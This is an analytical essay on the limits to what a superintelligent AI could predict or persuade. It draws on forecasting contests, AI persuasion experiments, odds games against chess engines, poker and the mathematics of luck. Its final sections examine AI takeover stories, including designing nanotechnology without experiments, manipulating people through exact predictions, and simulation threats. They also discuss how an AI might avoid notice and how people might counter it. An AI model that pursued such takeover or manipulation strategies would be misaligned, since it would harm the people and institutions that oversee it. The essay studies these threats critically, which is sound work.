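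A reply from 2026 objects more generally that the premises used in arguments from chaos would also show that humans can't plan well enough to build cities or reach the Moon. In simplified form, such an argument is that plans require prediction, chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and a superintelligence therefore couldn't plan well enough to outwit humanity. To limit the conclusion to superintelligence, one would have to add that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is to exploit, which is very hard to show.

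The objection works against the view that chaos keeps all agents near the human level, but not against Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some tasks have low ceilings. It also leaves open how much regularity remains. For day-by-day weather, there may be only enough to extend forecasts by a few days. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for most other things people care about.

### Three questions to ask

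When someone claims that chaos would stop a superintelligence, or that a superintelligence would see through it, three questions usually settle how much chaos matters:

1. Is the system chaotic at the scale that matters?
2. Does the plan need a long forecast?
3. Can the agent observe and correct as it goes?

The solar system is chaotic, but errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets take around five million years to grow 2.7-fold, which is too slow to matter for landing a probe on Mars. Nobody has a reliable value of λ, the rate at which errors grow, for elections or wars, so claims about them need other evidence.

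Nobody can forecast the weather for the whole of a three-week ocean crossing, but a ship's captain needs only the next few days' forecast at any time and can change course when it changes. A couple who must set the date of an outdoor wedding a year ahead need the long forecast. No adviser, however intelligent, can promise them a dry day, so the best advice is to choose a dry month and hire a tent.

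The third question often matters most, and its answer can change partway through a plan. A fraudster on the phone can hear the victim hesitate and respond within a second. If the same fraudster has to send one letter and wait, the fraud depends on predicting the victim's reaction correctly. An agent that must act in secret, or through people it can't watch, is closer to the fraudster sending a letter, and so are the AIs in some takeover stories.

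## Measuring how far people and events can be predicted and influenced

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They regard chess, where machines far outperform people, as unusual because few real-world tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion, and that most of the remaining error is irreducible.

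The trained humans may work in teams and use simple software. Narayanan and Kapoor admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. For example, forecasters can be badly calibrated (events they call 80% likely might happen only 70% of the time), and persuaders run out of patience.

### The ceiling in a Brier score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it probability q, then

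expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second term. For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Lower scores are better, so 0.21 is the best score even a perfect forecaster can expect. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% gets 0.25, which is only 0.04 worse than the perfect forecaster's expected score.

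As with the coin toss, the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can observe. If a candidate's private poll raises that chance from 70% to 90%, the best expected score for anyone who has seen the poll is 0.09.

The ceiling is hard to find because nobody can look up p. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven of them happen. The forecaster scores 0.21 and looks perfectly calibrated, but someone who could tell which seven would happen would have scored zero. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the ceiling.

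Small differences in skill are also hard to detect. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance to events whose true chance is 70%, and another gives them 60%, the first is more accurate. Showing this by the standards of the drug trials above (5% significance and 80% power) would take about 660 such questions.

### Sports, films and families

Some events do seem to have a low limit on how accurately they can be predicted. In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, with very simple statistical models. Scott Alexander describes the study in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published in August 2026. The sports model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record, and the film model used the number of screens and the volume of Google searches. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller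 than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for box-office takings. Reeves suggests that such models may already be close to the best anyone can do.

Alexander answers that the 3% looks larger when compared with other improvements. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error only twice as much as switching from the improved model to the market did. He also points out that sports leagues work hard to keep games uncertain, for instance by capping what each team can spend on players. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. The market was still only slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 13.0 points compared with 13.5 for the simple model.

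The sports result doesn't transfer easily to politics. The sports markets' Brier scores were about 0.04 better than always guessing 50%, which is the margin a perfect forecaster would achieve if every game had a 70% favourite. On the mostly geopolitical questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website, professional forecasters' scores were 0.13 better than always guessing 50%. Some of that margin comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, but it shows that world events are more predictable than professional sport.

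The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained about 20% of the variance in grades and material hardship, and only about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variance makes the typical error about 11% smaller than guessing the average for every family would. A simple model with four inputs did nearly as well as the best entries.

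That is strong evidence that better analysis of those data would have improved the predictions little. It is weaker evidence about how predictable lives are in general, because four thousand families are too few to reveal rare patterns and the data included nothing that happened after the child turned nine. The limit on accuracy would be higher for an agent that could read a family's messages and bank statements, but nobody knows how much higher.

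### AI against professional forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, which are AI models with added software for gathering news and combining forecasts. The score compares the probability each team gave the outcome that occurred. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the professionals gave that outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did.

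| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The bots showed no clear progress over the first four contests and then nearly caught up with the professionals. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a wider margin. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot that spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did so in the summer.

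Bots have also done well in open competition. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changes his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which was still under way. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots. He thinks the bots' main advantage is how much research they can do, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question.

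ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute warned that the results support parity more than an AI lead, and that the human forecasts dated from 2024.

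Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. This objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. *Not So Fast* also points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen.

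A forum analysis followed up the question of copying. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price in the question. None was demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always saying 50% gives 50, and 68.1 with it. Simply repeating the price would have given them 70.9. For many of these models, then, the crowd supplied most of the apparent skill. (The superforecasters saw the prices too.)

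### What a tie leaves open

Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and a bot forecasts 60% for each one while a professional forecasts 80%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.22, but the average of their forecasts, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21, which is the best possible. Two forecasters who have the same information but give different probabilities can't both be forecasting as well as possible, even if their scores are equal.

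Real bots show the same effect. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much of that difference could be luck, but it suggests that even the best bot lacked something the others had. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

The contests also cover only some kinds of question. An agent that wants to change events needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a strike is if the government cuts pensions, and must know whether the cut would cause the strike. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder to grade because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.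 The Forecasting Research Institute therefore has AI models forecast events in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision.

Both people and AI have been poor at forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. A single 5% event is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

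Bots that only match human superforecasters in accuracy can still change who has good forecasts. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's bot how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It read 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's bot said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

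### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander tried to estimate how well the best possible AI could forecast. He used a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect record scores about 100. Each estimate assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

The first uses the difference between simple models and prediction markets in the 2010 study. The second uses the difference between ordinary professionals and Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. The third uses chess, where the handicap a machine can give a champion indicates how far the champion falls short of perfect play.

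Alexander then imagined a prediction market at 50% on an event that will happen, with bettors roughly as good as the professionals. The third column of the table gives his figure for the average probability the best possible AI would assign to the event. The last two columns follow from that figure if the AI is well calibrated and half of the market's questions resolve yes.

| Basis of the estimate | Score at the ceiling | Average forecast | Typical forecasts | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
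|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

An average of 54% is a bigger improvement over 50% than it sounds, because it combines good calls with bad ones. An AI that assigns a 64% chance to about half the events and 36% to the other half will average 54% on the events that happen. It would be right 64% of the time on questions that the professionals consider a toss-up.

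The method's central assumption is its weakest part, because the size of one advance doesn't show how many more are possible. The first two figures are therefore guesses about the next step rather than estimates of a limit. The chess comparison is at least an attempt to measure the distance from perfect play, but a chess player can see the whole board, while a forecaster has incomplete information. Alexander says his arithmetic was approximate and relied increasingly on AI.

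The figures are also sensitive to small changes. Alexander puts Samotsvety at 50, based on the team's own account of its record, which he calls something of an advertisement. A reviewer suggested 40. That would cut Samotsvety's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5, and adding the same lead again to estimate AI's score would give 45 instead of 65. The chess estimate would also drop, because it uses this lead as its unit.

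Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people. His estimates don't establish that it will, but they show that a gain well short of clairvoyance could be valuable.

### Profits from prediction markets

The founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Someone with no skill who kept staking everything at fair odds would turn $35 into $2 million about once in 57,000 tries. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the Kalshi profits, since Preseen also came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup.

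Even if skill explains all of it, large profits don't require a large lead in accuracy. A bot that buys at 50 cents when the chance is 64%, as in Alexander's lowest estimate, earns an average of 28 cents per dollar staked. If it staked 28% of its money each time, it would typically go from $35 to $2 million in about 270 bets. The people on the other side of those bets weren't necessarily professionals. A bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets that a skilled person could recognize but wouldn't have time to look for. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat because his bot had already taken most of the easy profits.

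### Changing people's minds

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. The researchers compare the change with the change in a control group.

Before the large trials, it was unclear whether AI could persuade people better than humans could. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven studies and suggested that AI could match human persuaders, depending heavily on how people used it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) later found that chatbots shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate. But the human appeared in a video of at most a minute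 and couldn't respond to viewers.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 people and 19 models. One version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by almost 12 percentage points. A month later, about 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Models persuaded best when they used many facts and much evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

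Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.6-point larger shift in opinion. If that trend continued, a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would shift opinions by about five points more. That would matter in a close election, but it falls far short of controlling what people think. The trend is uncertain because, among the models that companies had refined for release, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

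*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides the best comparison with skilled people. AI and people argued for the same positions in text chats. AI shifted opinions by about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (including four world champions), 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 4.7 for randomly chosen people. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for around eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

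Coached debaters, who studied their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written instead, reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI in that round. But the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to keep its messages to about 50 words and send them at the speed of a human typist. Normally it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

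This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Per word, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, as we'd expect if people are already near the limit of what a short argument can do. But they also argued that human slowness rarely matters outside games like chess, and in this experiment it accounted for the AI's whole advantage. An AI campaigning by text message would have no reason to slow down. The experiment didn't test whether it would beat a good speaker face to face.

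### Asking people to act

People can change their opinions without sacrificing anything, so Narayanan and Kapoor made self-interest central to their prediction. They had criticised an earlier set of tests in which the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

Later experiments did ask people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which AI tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. It raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points in one study and by 12.8 in another, where it also raised donations by an average of 8 pence. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but it got signatures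 mainly from people who already supported it. Getting people to act on views they already hold is useful to a campaigner, but it is almost the opposite of persuading them to act against their interests.

Other trials involved small amounts of money. In the June study, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, but participants were giving away a £1 bonus. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) recorded, among other things, whether people invested bonus money. None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings or a password. Fraudsters attempt this every day but don't publish controlled trials, and researchers have good ethical reasons not to try it.

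### Whether the prediction has held

The forecasting half of the prediction has barely held so far. By summer 2026 the bots had matched a team of professionals, but none of the contests above showed them clearly ahead of such a team. The prediction looked much safer in mid-2025, when the professionals led by 20 points. It could still prove right if the bots level off near the professionals' scores. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

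Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would fail if bots beat a professional team by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, with both sides free to search for information and update their forecasts. A true lead of five points on Metaculus's scale, which means giving about 5% more probability to what happens, would usually be detectable even in a contest of 99 questions like the one in spring. A one-point lead would take many seasons to establish, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that it wasn't meaningful. The Forecasting Research Institute's new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, would at least replace the human forecasts from 2024.

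The persuasion half of the prediction has not been tested as worded, but the reasoning behind it is now weaker because trained people turned out not to be near the limit of how much text can change opinions. To refute the prediction, an AI would have to beat trained persuaders at getting people to make choices that clearly leave them worse off. In one ethical test, participants would earn a substantial sum over several days and then deal with an adviser who profits from their mistakes. The researchers would refund any losses afterwards. Experienced salespeople or reformed con artists would be a better comparison group than debaters.

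## Weighing skill against luck and resources

A perfect tic-tac-toe player only draws against a careful adult, but when moving first against someone who picks squares at random, the same player can win 191 games out of 192. The value of skill therefore depends partly on how many mistakes the other side makes.

Chess engines now beat the best players so reliably that ordinary games no longer measure the gap in skill, but games with a handicap can. If the engine starts without some of its pieces and the human then scores about half the points, the missing pieces measure how much material the engine's extra skill can replace.

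### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players call such handicaps "odds", and the early ones were small. Copeland's *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin* reports that the engine Komodo beat the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin 2.5–1.5 in 2017. Benjamin began one of the games with four extra moves already made. In April 2020 Komodo started a knight down against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. Smerdon won 5–1, according to Doggers in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, though many experts had expected him to lose heavily.

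An ordinary engine chooses its moves by assuming the best possible reply to each. When it is a knight down, every option then looks lost, and it doesn't favor moves that a person would find hard to answer. Volunteers who develop the free engine Leela Chess Zero ("Leela") addressed this by training it on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the retrained Leela scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at Smerdon's time limit. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives a closer comparison of the old and new versions. David Navara beat the old one 7–3 at knight odds in March 2024, and Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost to the new one 4.5–9.5 in December.

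Later results depend heavily on how long the human has to think. In the table, "blitz" means about three minutes each plus a second or two per move, and "classical" means at least an hour plus 30 seconds per move.

| Human side | Odds | Time limit | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | knight | blitz | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | knight | blitz | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | rook | blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
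| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | queen for knight | blitz | 20–14 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | knight | classical | 4.5–3.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | rook | classical | 9–22 |

Caruana was number two in the world at the time. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds-playing versions of Leela on his home computers, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura expected the rook to make more of a difference than it did. In the "queen for knight" games, Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 such games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move, and that only Xiong won more games than he lost.

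Benjamin's record shows the effect of time most clearly, because he played the same opponent at several handicaps. At ten minutes plus three seconds per move, he scored 94% with queen odds and 28% with rook odds, according to Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. With knight odds he scored about 10%, with one win, 14 draws and 62 losses. In the classical match, also at knight odds, he had roughly seven times as long to think, while Leela still took only a second or two per move. He won that match with two wins, five draws and one loss, a result Blass (2025) quotes in the same forum thread.

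Leela would have played worse with more time. Later in the thread, Kaufman (2025) explains that each handicap has a best search depth, because looking further "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". For queen odds, the best setting was only 800 positions per move. Uri Blass objected that a correct search would weigh the human's likely replies. Kaufman agreed, but said that nobody had found a better search for odds games. So the extra computation hurt Leela's play because its search relied on a poor model of its opponent.

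### What the handicaps measure

Chess ratings make these results comparable. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%. By this formula, Benjamin's results at ten minutes imply that getting a queen instead of a knight was worth about 850 points to him. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives a rule of thumb of 70 points for each pawn's worth of material, which would make the difference only 420. The same material advantage doesn't seem to be worth a fixed number of rating points.

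The effect of thinking time can also be measured in rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares Leela's rook-odds results at two speeds. In blitz against players from the world's top 50, Leela performed at a rating of 2909. In the classical games in Jerusalem, against players with an average rating of 2166, it performed at 2321, nearly 600 points lower. People overlook less when they have time to check each move, but the players in Jerusalem still had to play almost without error to win. Every winner had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90–92%.

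The blitz results are solid measurements, but the estimates for classical chess are much rougher. Leela Chess Zero estimates that a classical match would be fair for a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, at knight odds. The rook figure comes from 31 games, but the knight figure is based on little more than Benjamin's eight games and two played in Jerusalem.

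We can only guess how much larger a handicap a better engine could give. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the handicap that engines can now give top humans at 2.4 pawns. From the AI model Fable, he got an estimate that this would probably level off at 3 to 5 pawns with perfect play, and a claim that no AI could ever win without its queen. Alexander says he knows nothing about chess and couldn't follow the explanation. The claim about the queen is false in general, because Leela had 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses without its queen in one-minute games against very strong online players by January 2025. It may hold for classical games, where a knight is still about as much as Leela can give a strong grandmaster. Some limit certainly exists, because even a perfect player can't give checkmate with only a king.

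### A small edge, repeated

Many contests also involve luck. Suppose an agent wins each round of a game with probability p = 0.52, and the rounds are independent. After n rounds, its expected lead (rounds won minus rounds lost) is (2p − 1)n, while luck typically shifts the lead by about √n in either direction.

| Rounds | Expected lead | Typical effect of luck | Chance of winning the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
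| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 4 | 10 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 40 | 32 | 90% |
| 10,001 | 400 | 100 | 99.997% |

The agent is only slightly better than its opponent in any one round, but over many rounds its expected lead grows faster than the swings from luck. If it won 51% of rounds instead of 52%, it would need four times as many rounds for the same confidence of finishing ahead.

Chess at odds is partly a contest of this kind, with each move as a round. Leela avoids trading pieces and keeps the position complicated, so the human has more decisions to get right. In the queen-for-knight games, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

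### Poker

Poker involves much more luck, but programs have beaten professionals at it for years. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four specialists. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Luck alone would produce a win that large about once in 5,000 tries.

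Two years later Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. It won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.048 per hand. A single hand in such games typically swings a player's winnings by around 10 big blinds, some 200 times as much as Pluribus's average profit. By the standards of the drug trials above, the number of hands needed to show an edge is

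n = 7.84 × (swing per hand / profit per hand)²

which for Pluribus comes to about 340,000. Someone playing full time in a casino, at 30 hands an hour, would need more than five years. Over only 10,000 hands, a player with Pluribus's edge would lose money about 32% of the time.

Brown and Sandholm needed only 10,000 poker hands because they corrected the results for luck, such as a good card at the right moment. The correction cut the typical swing per hand to about 2.5 big blinds. Even so, the evidence was only moderately strong, since luck alone would produce a result that good about 3% of the time.

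An edge can therefore produce gains long before anyone can prove it exists. Pluribus's opponents were losing at a steady average rate from the first hand, but if they had tracked only their wins and losses, they could have blamed bad cards for years.

### Staking everything on one attempt

Good and bad luck tend to cancel out only over many attempts. In a single decisive attempt, an agent with a 52% chance of success fails 48% of the time, and one with a 95% chance still fails once in twenty. A positive expected profit doesn't prevent ruin either. An agent that stakes all its money on each round, with a 52% chance of doubling it and a 48% chance of losing it, makes an average profit of 4% per round, but its chance of avoiding bankruptcy for ten rounds is only about one in 690.

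An agent can also go broke before its edge has had time to matter. Suppose it starts with a units of money and its opponent with b, and they bet one unit per round until one of them has nothing left. Writing r for (1 − p)/p, the agent's chance of taking everything is

(1 − rᵃ) / (1 − rᵃ⁺ᵇ)

In an even game, an agent with a tenth of its opponent's money has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of winning all of it, whatever the size of the bets. If the agent instead has a 52% chance of winning each bet, its chance of taking all the money depends on bet size. The chance is 13% if each bet equals the agent's starting money, 55% if each bet is a tenth of that amount, and 98% if each is a fiftieth. A slight edge can overcome a tenfold disadvantage in resources, but only if the agent can make small bets and keep playing.

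These calculations assume that the rounds are independent. Suppose instead that a shared factor, such as whether the opponent has noticed a weakness in the agent's play, makes the agent's chance of winning either 57% in every round or 47% in every round, with both cases equally likely. Its chance of winning any single round is still 52% beforehand. But its chance of winning a majority of 1,001 rounds falls from 90% to 51%, and playing more rounds would not raise it, because the agent almost always wins the contest in the first case and almost always loses it in the second.

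By 2023 the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but researchers trained another program to look for its weaknesses. The American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned one of the tricks this second program found and beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. A thousand copies of the losing program would all have had the same weakness.

Luck is therefore unlikely to save the weaker side in a long contest of many separate rounds, but it could defeat a stronger side that must stake everything on one attempt. If each side can influence the form of the contest, the weaker one should prefer a few large rounds and the stronger one many small ones. People who make claims about an AI takeover often don't say which kind of contest they mean.

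### Where games mislead

In chess, Leela's opponents can't change the rules mid-game or switch off the computer, and Leela can't bribe anyone. Both players can also see the whole board. Poker players can't see all the cards, but they know which 52 are in the deck, whereas an agent in the real world may not even know who its opponents are.

Players receiving odds also have to play without help. Kaufman's $300 prize for the queen-for-knight challenge excluded anyone suspected of using an engine, since a player with those odds and the help of an ordinary engine should hardly ever lose to Leela. People facing a hostile AI could use other AIs, though those might be weaker or unreliable.

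Unlike a chess player, who can't bring in extra pieces during a game, an agent in the world may be able to earn money or recruit help before the contest that matters. A poor starting position could therefore matter much less than it does in chess. The other side can also gather resources if it notices in time.

Practice is another difference between playing chess at odds and trying to outmanoeuvre a government. By December 2025 Leela's odds-playing versions had played more than a million games on the website Lichess, and Kaufman regularly used the results to remove their bad openings. A loss did them no harm, and the next game started from the same position. Humans practised too, and Xiong had a losing score on his first day at queen-for-knight odds. An AI trying to outmanoeuvre a government could rehearse in simulation, but there is no record of a million earlier attempts from which to build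 the simulation.

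## Applying the checks to claims of catastrophe

Many warnings about superintelligence include a story about how it might defeat humanity. We can assess such a story by splitting it into steps, finding the hardest one, and working out whether the agent could do without it. This is more useful than arguing about how clever the agent could be, as critics often do. In all three claims below, an AI could end up in control of the world, but the abilities it would need are very different.

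### Nanotechnology by thought alone

In the first story, a superintelligence designs a self-copying microscopic machine by thought alone, meaning without doing experiments first. It gets somebody to make one, and soon has enough of them to overpower everyone. For this to work, existing data must contain the facts the design needs, and the AI must be able to compute how the machine will behave. The first machine must then work and keep copying itself outside the laboratory.

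A machine that copies itself is physically possible, since bacteria already do this. But bacteria evolved through an enormous number of failures, and a designer who can't test anything has to get the design right the first time.

Suppose the design depends on 100 facts that nobody has measured, such as how strongly a new part sticks to its neighbours in water. If the AI has a 95% chance of being right about each, independently, its chance of being right about all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If it can build and test the design, and each round of tests lets it correct 90% of its remaining errors, that chance rises to 61% after one round and 95% after two. An AI that instead cut its error rate from 5% to 1% by thinking harder would reach only 37%.

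The tightest limit is therefore missing information, and the AI has several ways around it. It could use only parts whose behaviour people have already measured, as engineers do when they build a bridge that stands up the first time. It could also try many designs. If each had a 0.6% chance of working, at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly work if their chances were independent, but they might all fail if they were based on the same wrong belief about chemistry. Or it could get a laboratory to run the experiments. The last two options require more than thought, so they bring back the bottlenecks of time, equipment and other people's cooperation.

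The best evidence for the claim would be several new molecular machines, each with many parts, that worked the first time anyone made them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. This is only a small step toward such evidence, because electronic parts come with published measurements and engineers have good software for simulating circuits. If stronger models needed as many rounds of testing as weaker ones, the claim would look even less likely.

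### A plan that depends on exact predictions

In the second story, an AI makes a carefully chosen remark and foresees the whole chain of reactions that leads to its victory. It has to know the first listener's state of mind, predict exactly what that person will do, and repeat this for everyone the effects reach, with no chance to correct mistakes.

Chaos is the tightest limit here. According to AI Impacts, errors in predicting chaotic neurons typically grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second. If that kind of chaos affected what someone said, predicting a ten-minute conversation word for word would require measurements at least e⁶⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, times as precise as the prediction, which is far beyond what any instrument could achieve.

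People are still predictable in many ways, as AI Impacts accepts, and we can often guess what they will do by imagining ourselves in their place. Someone who gets a job offer at twice their salary will probably take it, and we can predict that without modeling their neurons. But a plan that depends on 50 such predictions, each 90% likely to be right, works only 0.5% of the time if the AI can't make corrections.

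One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post says that an AI asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. It could instead watch how people react and adjust, like a pinball player who keeps nudging the ball. But then it would have to stay in contact with people, which would give them more chances to notice what it was doing. Another commenter suggests that if the AI had to keep renewing its influence over someone, a retreat in nature would be enough to clear that person's mind. People could also make some decisions at random, such as which inspector visits a data center, so that the AI couldn't prepare for a particular inspector.

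To test the claim, researchers could ask an AI for sealed predictions of what particular people will say in unfamiliar situations several days later, and compare them with guesses based on those people's habits. The story would be more plausible if the AI had a large lead in accuracy that didn't shrink as the days passed.

### Other arguments that chaos may weaken

As a starting point for discussion, AI Impacts lists several more arguments that chaos might affect. One is that an AI could become almost perfectly persuasive by testing messages on a simulated copy of its target. This won't work if chaos prevents any copy from staying accurate for long. The AI could still test messages on millions of real people, as advertisers do, and the persuasion trials described earlier showed large effects without any copies.

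In another argument, the AI threatens to simulate many copies of you and torture them unless you obey, and you can't be sure that you aren't one of the copies. AI Impacts points out that the copies would have to be good enough that you couldn't tell whether you were one. Chaos might make a copy stop behaving like the original after a second, but the copy could still be unsure which one it was. The difficulty of making such a copy at all is probably a bigger obstacle to the threat than chaos.

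The list also includes acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. Chaos rules out trades that depend on unpredictable details of the other agent's behaviour. AI Impacts notes that trades based on general knowledge of other agents could still be possible.

Some people argue that human-level AI must be possible because we could, if all else failed, simulate a brain. Chaos may make this harder, and by 2023 nobody had managed a lifelike simulation of even a worm with 302 neurons. But the case for human-level AI no longer depends much on this argument, because AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems without copying anyone's brain.

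### Power through software, money and people

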